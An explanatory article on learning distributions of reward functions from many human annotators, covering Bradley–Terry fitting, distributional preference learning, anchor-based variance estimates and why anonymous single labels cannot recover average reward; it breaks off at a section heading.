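# Learning a distribution of reward functions from many human evaluators, and how much data per user it takes

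## One reward function or many

A reward model is a program that scores a language model's possible responses, giving higher scores to those people like better. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training that shifts the language model towards responses that score well. Nobody can write down the right scores in advance, so developers infer them from preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt and a label recording which one a user preferred. Here, a user is any person whose preferences someone is trying to model. Users who labelled training data are also called annotators.

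The usual procedure assumes that all the labels come from a single reward function, a rule that gives every response a number, which people apply with some noise. But on Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness, annotators agree with one another only about 63% of the time, according to a figure cited in *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026). Some of the disagreement must come from carelessness and close calls, but some probably comes from people wanting different things, and a model with one reward function treats all of it as noise.

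The alternative is to infer a distribution over reward functions, that is, which reward functions exist in a population and how common each one is. Whether this is possible depends on the data, especially on how many labels each person provides.

### Fitting a single reward function

Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(a) for the reward of response a. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a user picks a over b with probability

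σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns a gap between two rewards into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 3 gives 95% and a gap of 4 gives 98%.

Maximum likelihood fitting then finds the reward function that maximizes the sum of log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all the preference pairs. Each term is the log of the probability that a candidate reward function assigns to the user's actual choice. A candidate that scores the winner one point above the loser contributes −0.31 for that pair, while one that scores the winner one point below contributes −1.31.

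In practice r is a neural network. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the common construction, which replaces the output layer of a pretrained language model with a head that produces one number. If the head is a weighted sum of the network's internal features (4,096 in LLaMA 7B), fitting the weights amounts to logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features.

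The formula uses only differences between rewards, so preference pairs determine rewards only up to an added constant. Adding 10 to every response's reward changes no probability. The constant can differ between prompts and between users, as Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) point out in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. A response that scores 5 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than one that scores 3 on another. *ResponseRank* (2025) states that rewards are comparable only between items, or features of items, connected by similar training comparisons.

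The scale of the rewards also needs a convention. Some of the models that Liu and colleagues review multiply the reward gap by a reliability parameter β, so that the choice probability becomes σ(β(r(a) − r(b))). Doubling β and halving every reward leaves this probability unchanged, so preference pairs alone cannot distinguish a person who cares more from one who answers more consistently. Setting β to 1 for everyone, as in the formula above, treats consistency as strength of preference. This is harmless when there is only one reward function, but it matters more when averaging over people.

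### Giving each user a reward function

Now let user u have a reward function r_u, and keep the Bradley–Terry model for each person separately. If a random member of the population labels a pair, the probability that a wins is the average of the individual probabilities:

P(a beats b) = E_u[σ(r_u(a) − r_u(b))],

where E_u means the average over users. With a finite number of user types, this is a weighted sum with one term per type, which makes it a mixture model. *MiCRo* (2025) uses a version in which the weights of the types depend on the prompt.

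Many researchers take the average reward, E_u[r_u(a)], as the target when one system has to serve everybody. The average reward doesn't involve σ, whereas the population's choice probability applies σ for each user before averaging, so the two can rank responses differently.

Shirali and colleagues give an example in which three equally common types of user differ over how long summaries should be. Type A strongly favours long summaries, type B strongly favours short ones, and type C mildly prefers a medium length.

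| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium has the lowest average reward. The formula gives these vote shares:

| | Type A | Type B | Type C | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium beats short | 73.1% | 4.7% | 73.1% | 50.3% |
| Medium beats long | 4.7% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 50.3% |
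| Short beats long | 1.8% | 98.2% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Medium wins both of its contests by a hair. A single reward function fitted to unlimited votes gives short and long the same reward and puts medium about 0.013 above them. So the fit ranks first the length that the average reward ranks last. Type A would get 4 from a long summary and type B would get 4 from a short one, but each of them can cast only one vote per comparison, and σ is nearly flat by the time a gap reaches 4. (The fitted ranking follows Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of wins.)

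The single fit also reproduces all three vote shares exactly, so a developer who checked its predictions against the votes would find nothing wrong. Shirali and colleagues prove that a mixture of Bradley–Terry models is not, in general, a Bradley–Terry model, but the symmetry of this example hides the misfit. The margin is also so small that it would take roughly 100,000 votes on one pair to put a 50.3% share two standard errors above a tie. With fewer votes, the fitted order is close to random. The more practical fault is that the fit treats the three lengths as nearly equal when their average rewards differ by a third of a point.

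The disagreement between votes and average reward can be much larger. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) consider an option that 70% of users value at 1 and 30% value at −M, and an alternative that everyone values at 0. If M is 4, the option wins 51.7% of the votes and its average reward is −0.5. Raising M to 40 lowers the average reward to −11.3, but the option still wins 51.2% of the votes.

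Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use the term "mythical user" for the person whose preferences a single fitted reward function would represent. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) had earlier simulated such a case in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*. One simulated annotator likes iced coffee and another likes it hot, but the dataset doesn't record who gave which label, and the fitted model settles on lukewarm coffee, which neither enjoys. Similarly, when half the simulated labels favoured short sentences and half favoured long ones, the tuned language model wrote many medium-length sentences. When the labels came from one simulated annotator who liked both short and long sentences, the model learned to write both.

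There is also some indirect evidence from real people. Shirali and colleagues used a Pew survey question that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated separate reward functions for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. A single reward function fitted to all three groups would rank the third of the four answers first, although it was only the second or third choice of each group. The average reward was highest for "not at all likely". Respondents didn't compare pairs of responses, so the result shows that real opinions can differ in ways that make a single fit disagree with the average reward, but not how often this happens in preference data.

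All of this is a failure only if average reward is the right target. Someone who thinks each person should have one vote, however strongly they feel, could defend medium summaries, since medium beats both of the others. Aouad and colleagues justify the average with Harsanyi's theorem, a classic argument in economics for adding up utilities. Shirali and colleagues argue from the fact that each user's rewards contain an unknown constant. They show that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of rewards (plus a constant) rank responses the same way whatever the users' constants are. Equal weights are then the natural choice. Their argument doesn't change the convention about β, however, so the average still gives more weight to people who answer consistently.

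### Three meanings of "distributional"

Researchers describe quite different models as distributional, and the word can refer to any of three things.

A *score distribution* is the spread of scores that a population gives one response, with no record of which user gave which score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) estimate score distributions in *Distributional Preference Learning*. Wang and colleagues estimate them with a diffusion model, a kind of generative network, from which they can draw any number of scores per response. Score distributions are useful for detecting disagreement. When Wang and colleagues compared theirs with repeated human ratings, the predicted scores split into separate peaks more often when the raters disagreed more.

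A *distribution over reward functions* keeps each user's scores together. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) takes this approach. Each reward function in its distribution represents a coherent viewpoint and can be used to train a separate language model.

The summary example shows what is lost when the scores for each length are considered separately. One third of users give short summaries a 4 and the rest give them a 0, and the same is true of long summaries. In a second population, one third of users have rewards (4, 1, 4) for short, medium and long summaries, and two thirds have (0, 1, 0). Each length has the same score distribution as in the first population, and therefore the same average reward. But giving each user their favourite length raises the average reward from 1.33 to 3 in the first population, because types A and B prefer opposite lengths, and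 only to 2 in the second. Deciding whether personalisation is worthwhile therefore requires knowing the distribution over reward functions, and personalising also requires working out which reward function a given user has.

Protecting a minority requires similar information. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their votes makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly and hurts poorer students badly. A wide score distribution for answers about the grant would be a warning sign, but a developer needs whole reward functions to see that the same students lose out across many answers.

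Even those do not settle which response to choose. One rule is to choose the response that gives its worst-off user the highest reward. For the three summary types, that is medium, which gives everyone 1. Subtracting 4 from all of type B's rewards changes nobody's choices, but the rule then selects short. Protecting the worst-off user therefore requires a common zero point, which preference pairs cannot provide. Aouad and colleagues get one by assuming an "outside option" that every user values at 0.

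The remaining meaning is *a modeller's uncertainty*. The spread reflects how little data the modeller has, not differences between people, and it shrinks as more data arrives. *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) uses "distributional reward model" in this sense, giving a wide distribution to an item that people have compared only a few times. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several ways of estimating this uncertainty, including training a group of reward models and measuring how much their scores differ. Such estimates help developers choose which pairs to label next. They can also stop a language model from optimizing for high scores that are based on little data.

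*RewardUQ* explicitly assumes that there is one true, deterministic reward function and that all irreducible randomness is in the labels. Under that assumption, disagreement between people looks like random noise. With enough votes from the three summary types, a group of reward models would converge on medium being ahead by 0.013 and show almost no uncertainty, even though the users are sharply divided.

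### Users and pairs per user

A preference dataset has a number of users, n, and a number of labelled pairs traceable to each user, d. If every user labels the same number of pairs, the total is n × d. Gölz and colleagues set up their analysis in these terms. A dataset that doesn't record which labels came from the same user is anonymous, and for learning about individuals it is equivalent to one with d = 1.

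The total number of labels in a dataset can be misleading because it doesn't show how many each person gave. Aiyer and Shao (2026) note in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* that a January 2024 dataset from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two language models, held 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users, which is fewer than three votes each on average. A laboratory could collect the same number of labels by asking 100 people for 2,400 each, but it would learn different things.

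Adding users makes estimates of the population's vote shares more precise, but it doesn't show how one person's answers are related. The two summary populations above have identical vote shares on all three comparisons, so a dataset with one label per user is not enough to distinguish them, whatever its size. A second label per user makes this possible. Suppose each person compares medium with short and then medium with long, and the noise in the two answers is independent. About 19% of people in the first population reject medium both times, compared with about 35% in the second.

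More pairs per user make the estimate of each user's reward function more accurate, but they don't show what people outside the dataset prefer. If 1% of a population shares an unusual reward function, a random sample of 100 users has a 37% chance of including nobody from that group, however many labels each user supplies. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) gives a general error bound in which, for a fixed number of raters, part of the error remains even as the number of examples from each rater goes to infinity.

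Extra users also cannot always replace repeated questions to the same user. Aiyer and Shao study the task of ranking language models by average reward when each sampled user compares one pair of models d times on one task. They prove that the required d grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average reward that the ranking must resolve, and that no finite number of users removes this requirement. Their result treats a user's repeated answers as independent draws, but real people remember what they said. Gölz and colleagues allow for this in their model, where a user who sees the same pair twice may repeat their first answer, in which case the second label adds no information. Asking about different pairs avoids this problem but requires another assumption about how a user's rewards on one prompt relate to their rewards on another.

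## Distributional preference learning: a range of scores for each response

When people want different things, their preference labels conflict. Distributional preference learning (DPL), which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses these conflicts to estimate a distribution of scores for each response. It needs only one label per user and no user IDs, but it assumes that the scores of two responses vary independently, which real preferences often violate.

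### Hidden context and Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the labelling instructions, the day of the week or a momentary mistake. They write u(a, z) for the reward of response a in hidden context z, and assume that people always pick the response with the higher reward, or choose at random with equal probability if the rewards are equal. There is no separate noise term because noise counts as part of z. Users who each follow the Bradley–Terry model fit this framework if z includes both the user and a random disturbance to each score.

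A single reward function has to combine all these contexts somehow. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry fitting ranks responses by Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the others. Their proof assumes unlimited labels, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward function that can give each response any value. At the best fit, the derivative of the loss with respect to each response's reward is zero, which requires

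Σ_c σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ_c P(a beats c).

The sums run over all responses c, and a response's comparison with itself counts as half a win. The left side is the number of wins the fitted model predicts for a when a is compared once with every response, and the right side is the number a actually gets on average. The fit therefore matches each response's total wins, but not necessarily its result against any particular response. Since the left side rises with r(a), a response with more wins must have a higher reward.

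Borda count largely ignores how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it amounts to replacing each reward with its percentile among all the rewards in the same context, then averaging over contexts. One of their examples has three responses:

| | Rewards | Average reward | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 for 60% of users, 0 for the rest | 6 | 0.57 |
| b | 3 for 90% of users, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 0.60 |
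| c | 2 for everyone | 2 | 0.33 |

Response a has the highest average reward and also beats each of the others with 60% of the votes. The fit still ranks b first because b beats c with 90% of the votes.

That outcome depends on how often c appears. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a response's Borda count here is its chance of beating a response drawn from the distribution that supplied the comparisons. If a and b are equally common and c makes up less than a quarter of the draws, a comes first. Halpern and colleagues note that language models often generate many paraphrases of the same answer. Adding paraphrases of c could therefore move b above a without any change in what people want.

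Users could also change the result by lying. When all three responses are equally common, a would overtake b if slightly more than 10% of the population, all of whom favor a, claimed to prefer c to b.

Gölz and colleagues give a limit on how much average reward this ranking can lose. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and all users share the same reliability parameter β, the best average reward is at most

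[(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)]²

times that of the Borda winner. This is about 1.2 when β is 1 and about 25 when β is 10, so the guarantee is weakest when people answer most consistently.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also give a condition under which the Borda ranking agrees with average reward. People's deviations from the average must be independent from one response to the next and have the same distribution for every response. The distribution must also meet a mild technical condition, which normal and uniform distributions satisfy. Slips of attention might behave like this, but lasting tastes usually don't. In the table above, the distributions differ, because scores for response a vary enormously while scores for response c don't vary at all. In the earlier example about summary length, the deviations aren't independent, because people who rate long summaries above average rate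 short ones below it.

### The two versions of the method

The Bradley–Terry model implicitly gives each response a distribution of scores, because it is equivalent to adding independent random noise to each response's reward and picking the response with the higher total. This noise has the same spread for every response, whereas DPL lets the spread differ between responses and learns it from the votes.

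In the *mean-and-variance* version, the reward network has two outputs for each response, a mean m(a) and a standard deviation s(a), and the scores follow a normal distribution. (A function called softplus, log(1 + e^x), keeps s positive.) The model treats a label as a comparison between one score drawn for a and another drawn independently for b. The difference between these scores is also normal, with mean m(a) − m(b) and variance s(a)² + s(b)², so

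P(a beats b) = Φ((m(a) − m(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the user chose a, the loss is −log P(a beats b). Statisticians call this a probit loss.

Suppose that m(a) is 1, m(b) is 0 and both standard deviations are 1. The model predicts a 76% chance that a wins, and the loss is 0.27 if a wins and 1.43 if b wins. Raising s(a) to 3 lowers the predicted chance to 62% and changes the losses to 0.47 and 0.98. The wider distribution has the lower average loss once b gets more than about 30% of the votes, so split votes lead to wide score distributions.

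The *categorical* version uses ten evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1. For each response, the network outputs a probability p_i(a) for each score i, and the model predicts

P(a beats b) = Σ_i Σ_j p_i(a) p_j(b) w_ij,

where w_ij is 1 if score i is higher than score j, ½ if they are equal and 0 if i is lower. The loss is again the negative log of the probability of the user's choice. This version can represent two opposed camps by putting half of the probability on 0 and half on 1, whereas a normal distribution always has a single peak in the middle. But Siththaranjan and colleagues found that they needed to stabilize training with a small bonus for spread-out distributions, so some of the estimated spread may come from the bonus instead of the votes.

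To summarize how much hidden context affects a whole dataset, they adapt the r² statistic from regression:

r² = Var[m(a)] / (Var[m(a)] + E[s(a)²]).

The variance and the expectation are over responses. If the means have a variance of 4 and the average variance within a response is 1, r² is 0.8. The method attributes the remaining 0.2 of the variation to hidden context.

### Tests with synthetic and human data

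Siththaranjan and colleagues first tried DPL on a synthetic problem where the options are numbers from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, option a always has reward a. From 0.8 upwards, its reward is 2a in half of the contexts and 0 in the other half. Every option a therefore has an average reward of a, so option 1 has the highest average. But option 1 has a Borda count of 0.55, compared with 0.89 for option 0.79. The standard fit closely followed Borda count, as expected from the theorem, while DPL correctly gave wide distributions to the options above 0.8.

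Their larger experiment used Anthropic-HH, also known as HH-RLHF. Annotators had labelled one part of this dataset by choosing the more helpful and honest response, and the other by choosing the more harmless one. The reward model's input didn't include the instruction, but in the original data it could be inferred from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. So the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the dataset under the opposite instruction. When GPT-3.5 used the same instruction as the original annotators, it agreed with them 63% of the time.

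The mean-and-variance version gave an r² of 0.89 for helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for harmlessness data alone and 0.53 for the two combined. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the conflict, but their values for the same data differ so much that an r² seems to mean little by itself.

The researchers then took 187 pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each pair had one safe answer and one harmful answer. They counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer higher. They also measured how well each model predicted which of two answers to ordinary prompts annotators had found more helpful. The risk-averse versions in the table rank answers by the 1st percentile of their score distribution instead of the mean, which for a normal distribution is m − 2.33s.

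| Reward model | Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

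Both DPL models did worse than the standard model when responses were ranked by mean score. They did better than the standard model when the ranking was risk-averse and penalized a wide spread of scores, because harmful answers tended to score well for helpfulness and badly for harmlessness. The mean-and-variance version then beat the standard model by 9 of the 187 pairs, and the categorical version by 22. The researchers didn't train a chatbot on any of these reward models, so the effect on a chatbot's answers is unknown.

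The hidden context in this experiment was the labelling instruction, and GPT-3.5 supplied half of the labels. The results show that DPL can detect a large conflict that researchers built into a dataset, but they are not direct evidence that it can measure differences between users.

### When scores are not independent

Both versions of DPL draw the scores of the two responses, a and b, independently. This amounts to having one random user score a and another score b, but in a real comparison the same person judges both.

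Suppose that every user scores b exactly 0.5 higher than a, and that scores for each response vary across users with a standard deviation of 3. If people always choose the response they score higher, b gets 100% of the votes. Given the correct means and standard deviations, the mean-and-variance model predicts only Φ(0.5/√18), or 55%.

Fitting removes this error by shrinking the spread. If the gap in means stays at 0.5, s has to fall from 3 to about 0.15 before the model predicts that b gets even 99% of the votes. If users instead follow the Bradley–Terry model, b gets 62% of the votes and the fitted s is about 1.1, even if every user has identical scores. So in this case s measures how inconsistently people answer and doesn't measure how much their scores differ.

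More generally, if two responses have the same true standard deviation s and their scores have correlation ρ, a fit that gets the gap in means right will estimate a standard deviation of s√(1 − ρ). This estimate is too small when the correlation is positive and too large, by a factor of up to √2, when it is negative. The scores of a refusal and a harmful answer can be negatively correlated, because the context that favours one counts against the other.

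Some of the lost variation comes from constants in users' rewards that don't affect their choices, but some of it does matter. For example, two answers about paying for college might both recommend the Pell Grant. Low-income students may value both highly while other students value neither, so the scores vary widely but rise and fall together. Small values of s fit votes between these two answers better, while large values better fit votes between either one and an answer that leaves out the grant. The model has only one s for each answer, so it can't fit both sets of votes well.

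Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested the independence assumption on real annotators in *Diverging Preferences*, using two datasets in which several people judged each pair. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators rated each response from 1 to 5. Annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. In samples the researchers examined by hand, length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of the HelpSteer2 disagreements.

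Zhang and colleagues point out that annotators tend to give similar responses similar scores, and therefore subtract 2ρs(a)s(b) from the variance of the difference between two responses' scores during training. They set ρ in proportion to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie. They also change the loss to use ties and to distinguish slight from strong preferences, both of which the original loss ignores.

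They scored each model on how often it predicted an annotator's choice and on how well it detected divisive pairs. The detection score is the chance that the model ranks a random divisive pair as more divisive than a random pair on which people agreed, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
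| Original mean-and-variance | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Revised mean-and-variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |

The original method detected some disagreement but predicted choices much less accurately. The revision restored the accuracy but improved disagreement detection on HelpSteer2 by only 0.009. Zhang and colleagues changed several things at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from modelling the correlation. The original loss had matched the standard model's accuracy on HH-RLHF, so its poor accuracy here may be partly due to the datasets or the training setup.

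### Fixing the zero and the scale with anchors

Even if scores really were independent, preference pairs would not determine the means and standard deviations. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove that two transformations leave every predicted vote share unchanged:

- adding the same constant to all the means
- multiplying all the means and all the standard deviations by the same positive number.

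Means of 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 therefore fit exactly as well as means of 10 and 0 with standard deviations of 10. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and here the multiplier can too.

Neither transformation changes which of two answers to a prompt has the higher 1st percentile, so the risk-averse ranking is unaffected. But comparing spreads across prompts, for instance to find the most divisive topics, is unreliable without some further assumption. So is r², because it can change if the constant and multiplier vary between prompts, although it stays the same if one constant and one multiplier apply to the whole dataset.

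Many datasets also have only two responses per prompt, so there is only one vote share from which to determine two means and two standard deviations. This is impossible unless the network can apply what it learned from other prompts. Even with the zero and the scale fixed, a prompt would need at least four responses, with every pair compared, to have as many vote shares as unknowns.

One remedy is to collect judgments of single responses as well as pairs. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) does this with a successor to the categorical version. The model scores responses on a scale of whole-number ratings, and labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" assign each response to one part of the scale. Adding these labels raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points, depending on model size. The method still assumes independent scores. It also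 counts a tie as a loss for both responses, so two responses that certainly deserve the same rating each get a 0% chance of winning. The benchmarks only test which response ranks higher, so they can't show whether a distribution with two peaks corresponds to two groups of users.

Fang and colleagues apply a similar idea to the mean-and-variance version and prove that it works under the model's assumptions. They ask two *anchor* questions about each response: is its score at least τ₁, and is it at least a higher threshold τ₂? Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of a yes, and let z₁ = Φ⁻¹(q₁) and z₂ = Φ⁻¹(q₂). Then

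s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and m = τ₁ + s z₁.

For example, let a score of 0 mean "acceptable" and a score of 1 mean "good". If 84% of people call a response acceptable and 50% call it good, then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so m and s are both 1. If only 69% call another response acceptable and 50% call it good, m is still 1 but s is 2. This assumes that everyone means the same thing by "acceptable" and "good". If some people grade more harshly than others, that difference becomes part of s.

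Fang and colleagues train on preference pairs and anchors together by adding the anchor loss, weighted by λ, to the probit loss. They prove that the error in both m and s shrinks at a rate set by the smaller of the two datasets, so extra preference pairs can't make up for a shortage of anchors. In simulations with 10,000 training examples, their model recovered both the means and the standard deviations, while the model trained on pairs alone did not. However, they generated the simulated votes from the independent-scores formula. If scores were correlated, as in the example where everyone prefers b by 0.5, fitting the anchors would give a standard deviation of 3 while fitting the votes would push it towards 0, so the result would be a compromise.

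They also trained on four datasets in which pairs had received split votes. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref scored 71.7% with the Bradley–Terry loss and 73.2% with the mean-and-variance loss. Adding anchors raised the score to between 78.4% and 82.1%. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, however, a version with anchors scored 58.2%, below Bradley–Terry's 59.3%. When Fang and colleagues used the anchored model to pick the best of several answers, ranking by a lower percentile gave better results, although another reward model, rather than people, judged the answers.

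The anchors in these experiments didn't come from users either. Fang and colleagues took them from an existing reward model or from DeepSeek models acting as judges, which may have improved accuracy simply by adding a stronger model's knowledge. More importantly, each response received one overall score, which the researchers compared with the two thresholds. The formulas for m and s need the share of people who would say yes, but a single judge gives only a yes or a no. These anchors can therefore put responses on a common scale but contain no information about how much people disagree.

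HelpSteer2 comes closer to what the formulas require, because several people rated each response. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict the distribution of these ratings without using preference pairs. The model scored 0.648 for detection on HelpSteer2, compared with 0.582 for their revised mean-and-variance model, but its accuracy was slightly lower, at 65.9%.

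## What one comparison per user cannot reveal

Suppose 10,000 users each compare the same two responses once, and the votes split 50–50. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) describes three populations that would produce this result. In the first, every user leans toward one response at one moment and the other at the next. In the second, half of the users firmly prefer one response and half firmly prefer the other. In the third, nobody has a preference, but the form requires an answer, so everyone clicks at random.

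A developer would want to average out the coin-flippers' labels as noise, perhaps give each of the two camps its own version of the chatbot, and ask the third population a better question. But the anonymous data look the same in all three cases, so any test for telling two of these populations apart will be wrong at least half the time for one of them, however many people vote.

Asking about more pairs adds more vote shares and nothing else. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, treat the choice probability for each pair as the preference information that such data encode. They prove that Bradley–Terry fitting finds the reward function whose predicted probabilities come closest to the true ones, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. (They measure closeness by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference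 between two distributions.)

Several vote shares together can sometimes rule out a single Bradley–Terry reward function. With a single function, the chance that response 1 beats response 2, times the chance that 2 beats 3, times the chance that 3 beats 1, must equal the same product with every result reversed. Shirali and colleagues consider a population in which half of the users give the three responses rewards of 1, 2 and 3 and the other half give them 1, 2 and 4. The two products are then 0.0478 and 0.0491. Detecting such a small difference takes many votes, and even then everyone might have the same tastes but make mistakes in a way that the Bradley–Terry model doesn't describe.

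### Why anonymous votes cannot rank by average reward

A developer might not care why people disagree and only want to know which response has the highest average reward. Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous pairs are not enough for this either. Their proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some method ranks responses by average reward correctly, with a probability better than chance, once it has N labels. N may depend on the average rewards, but not on how individual users' rewards vary around them.
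2. Take any population and choose a number γ greater than 1. Keep a fraction 1/γ of the users and multiply their rewards by γ. Replace everyone else with indifferent users, who give every response a reward of 0. The average rewards stay the same, so the correct ranking and N stay the same too.
3. As γ grows, almost every label comes from an indifferent user, and N labels become practically indistinguishable from N coin tosses. The method must therefore produce the correct ranking from coin tosses with a probability better than chance.
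4. The same argument applies to a population with any other ranking. With two responses, the method would have to put a first more than half the time and b first more than half the time, given the same coin tosses. With k responses, it would have to produce each of the k! possible rankings with a probability above 1/k!, and these probabilities would add up to more than 1.

For example, suppose that every user initially scores a one point above b:

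| γ | Users who care | Their reward gap | Average gap | Votes for a | Votes needed to put a two standard errors above a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 73.1% | about 15 |
| 10 | 10% | 10 | 1 | 55.0% | about 400 |
| 100 | 1% | 100 | 1 | 50.5% | about 40,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 | 50.05% | about 4 million |

The result holds for any choice model in which the probability of picking a response changes continuously with the reward gap. Siththaranjan and colleagues had proved a version for users who always pick the response they score higher, and Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang one for the Bradley–Terry model.

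Limiting rewards, on the grounds that no real user cares a thousand times more than another, blocks this proof because γ can no longer grow indefinitely, but it doesn't make the ranking learnable. In the earlier example from Aouad and colleagues, an option with an average reward of −0.5 gets 51.7% of the votes against an alternative that everyone values at 0. If every user valued the option at about 0.07, it would get the same share, but its average reward would be positive. No number of anonymous votes on this pair alone can therefore determine which option is better on average. A limit on rewards can still limit the loss from choosing wrongly, as in the bound by Gölz and colleagues.

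One comparison per user also cannot reveal the variance of users' reward gaps. A 50–50 vote could come from users who all have a gap of 0 (variance 0), from two equal groups with gaps of 2 and −2 (variance 4), or from two equal groups with gaps of 4 and −4 (variance 16). Shirali and colleagues prove that no *M-estimator*, a method that minimizes a loss summed over the data, can recover the variance from anonymous data. Most methods for training reward models are M-estimators. With unlimited data, such a loss depends on the users only through the vote shares.

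### A second label from the same user

Shirali and colleagues use a second label to improve direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO treats

κ log(π(a) / π_ref(a))

as the reward of response a. Here π(a) is the probability that the current language model produces a, π_ref(a) is the probability that the original model produced it, and κ controls how far the model may move from the original. DPO fits these rewards with the Bradley–Terry loss, so when users disagree it follows Borda count, as an ordinary reward model does.

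The trouble is that DPO applies σ to the average reward gap, while the true vote share is an average of σ over users. A Taylor expansion gives a better approximation:

P(a beats b) ≈ σ(g) + ½ σ″(g) V,

where g is the average reward gap between a and b, V is the variance of that gap across users, and σ″ is the second derivative of σ. Ordinary DPO keeps only the first term. The second term is negative when g is positive and positive when g is negative, so disagreement pulls the predicted vote share towards 50%. If half of the users have a gap of 0 and half have a gap of 2, the first term alone predicts that a gets 73.1% of the votes. Adding the second lowers the prediction to 68.6%, close to the true share of 69.0%.

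To estimate V, Shirali and colleagues collect two labels from each user, which can be about different prompts. They train an additional network to predict the probability that one user makes a given pair of choices. For a single question, let J₁ be the predicted probability that a user asked twice picks a both times, and J₂ the probability that the user picks a and then b. Then

V ≈ [J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)²] / σ′(g)².

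If user u picks a with probability p_u, J₁ is the average of p_u² and J₂ is the average of p_u(1 − p_u). Their sum is the average of p_u, so the numerator is the variance of p_u across users. Dividing by the squared slope of σ converts this into a variance of rewards. If no user in the dataset answered the same question twice, the network has to extrapolate J₁ and J₂.

The conversion is accurate only for small gaps. For two equal camps with gaps of 2 and −2, it gives a variance of 2.3 instead of the true 4. For camps with gaps of 4 and −4, it gives 3.7 instead of 16.

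Shirali and colleagues tested the correction on simulated users, with 40 prompts and 40 responses arranged around a circle. There were three equally common types of user. One preferred responses at the prompt's position, another preferred those 10 places before it, and the third preferred those 10 places after it. The average reward was highest near the two outer positions, but ordinary DPO favoured responses near the middle. The corrected version favoured the outer positions, and it came closer to the best possible policy when they made the correction stronger than the theory suggests.

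The correction can also make things worse. In the summary-length example, medium has the lowest average reward, but a reward function fitted with the true variances would put it 0.11 ahead of short and long, compared with 0.013 for the uncorrected fit. With only one pair, the correction at its theoretical strength can't overturn a majority vote unless V is greater than 4, and in this example V is about 3.6 for medium against either of the other lengths. This may help explain why a stronger correction worked better in the simulation.

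### One label from every type of user

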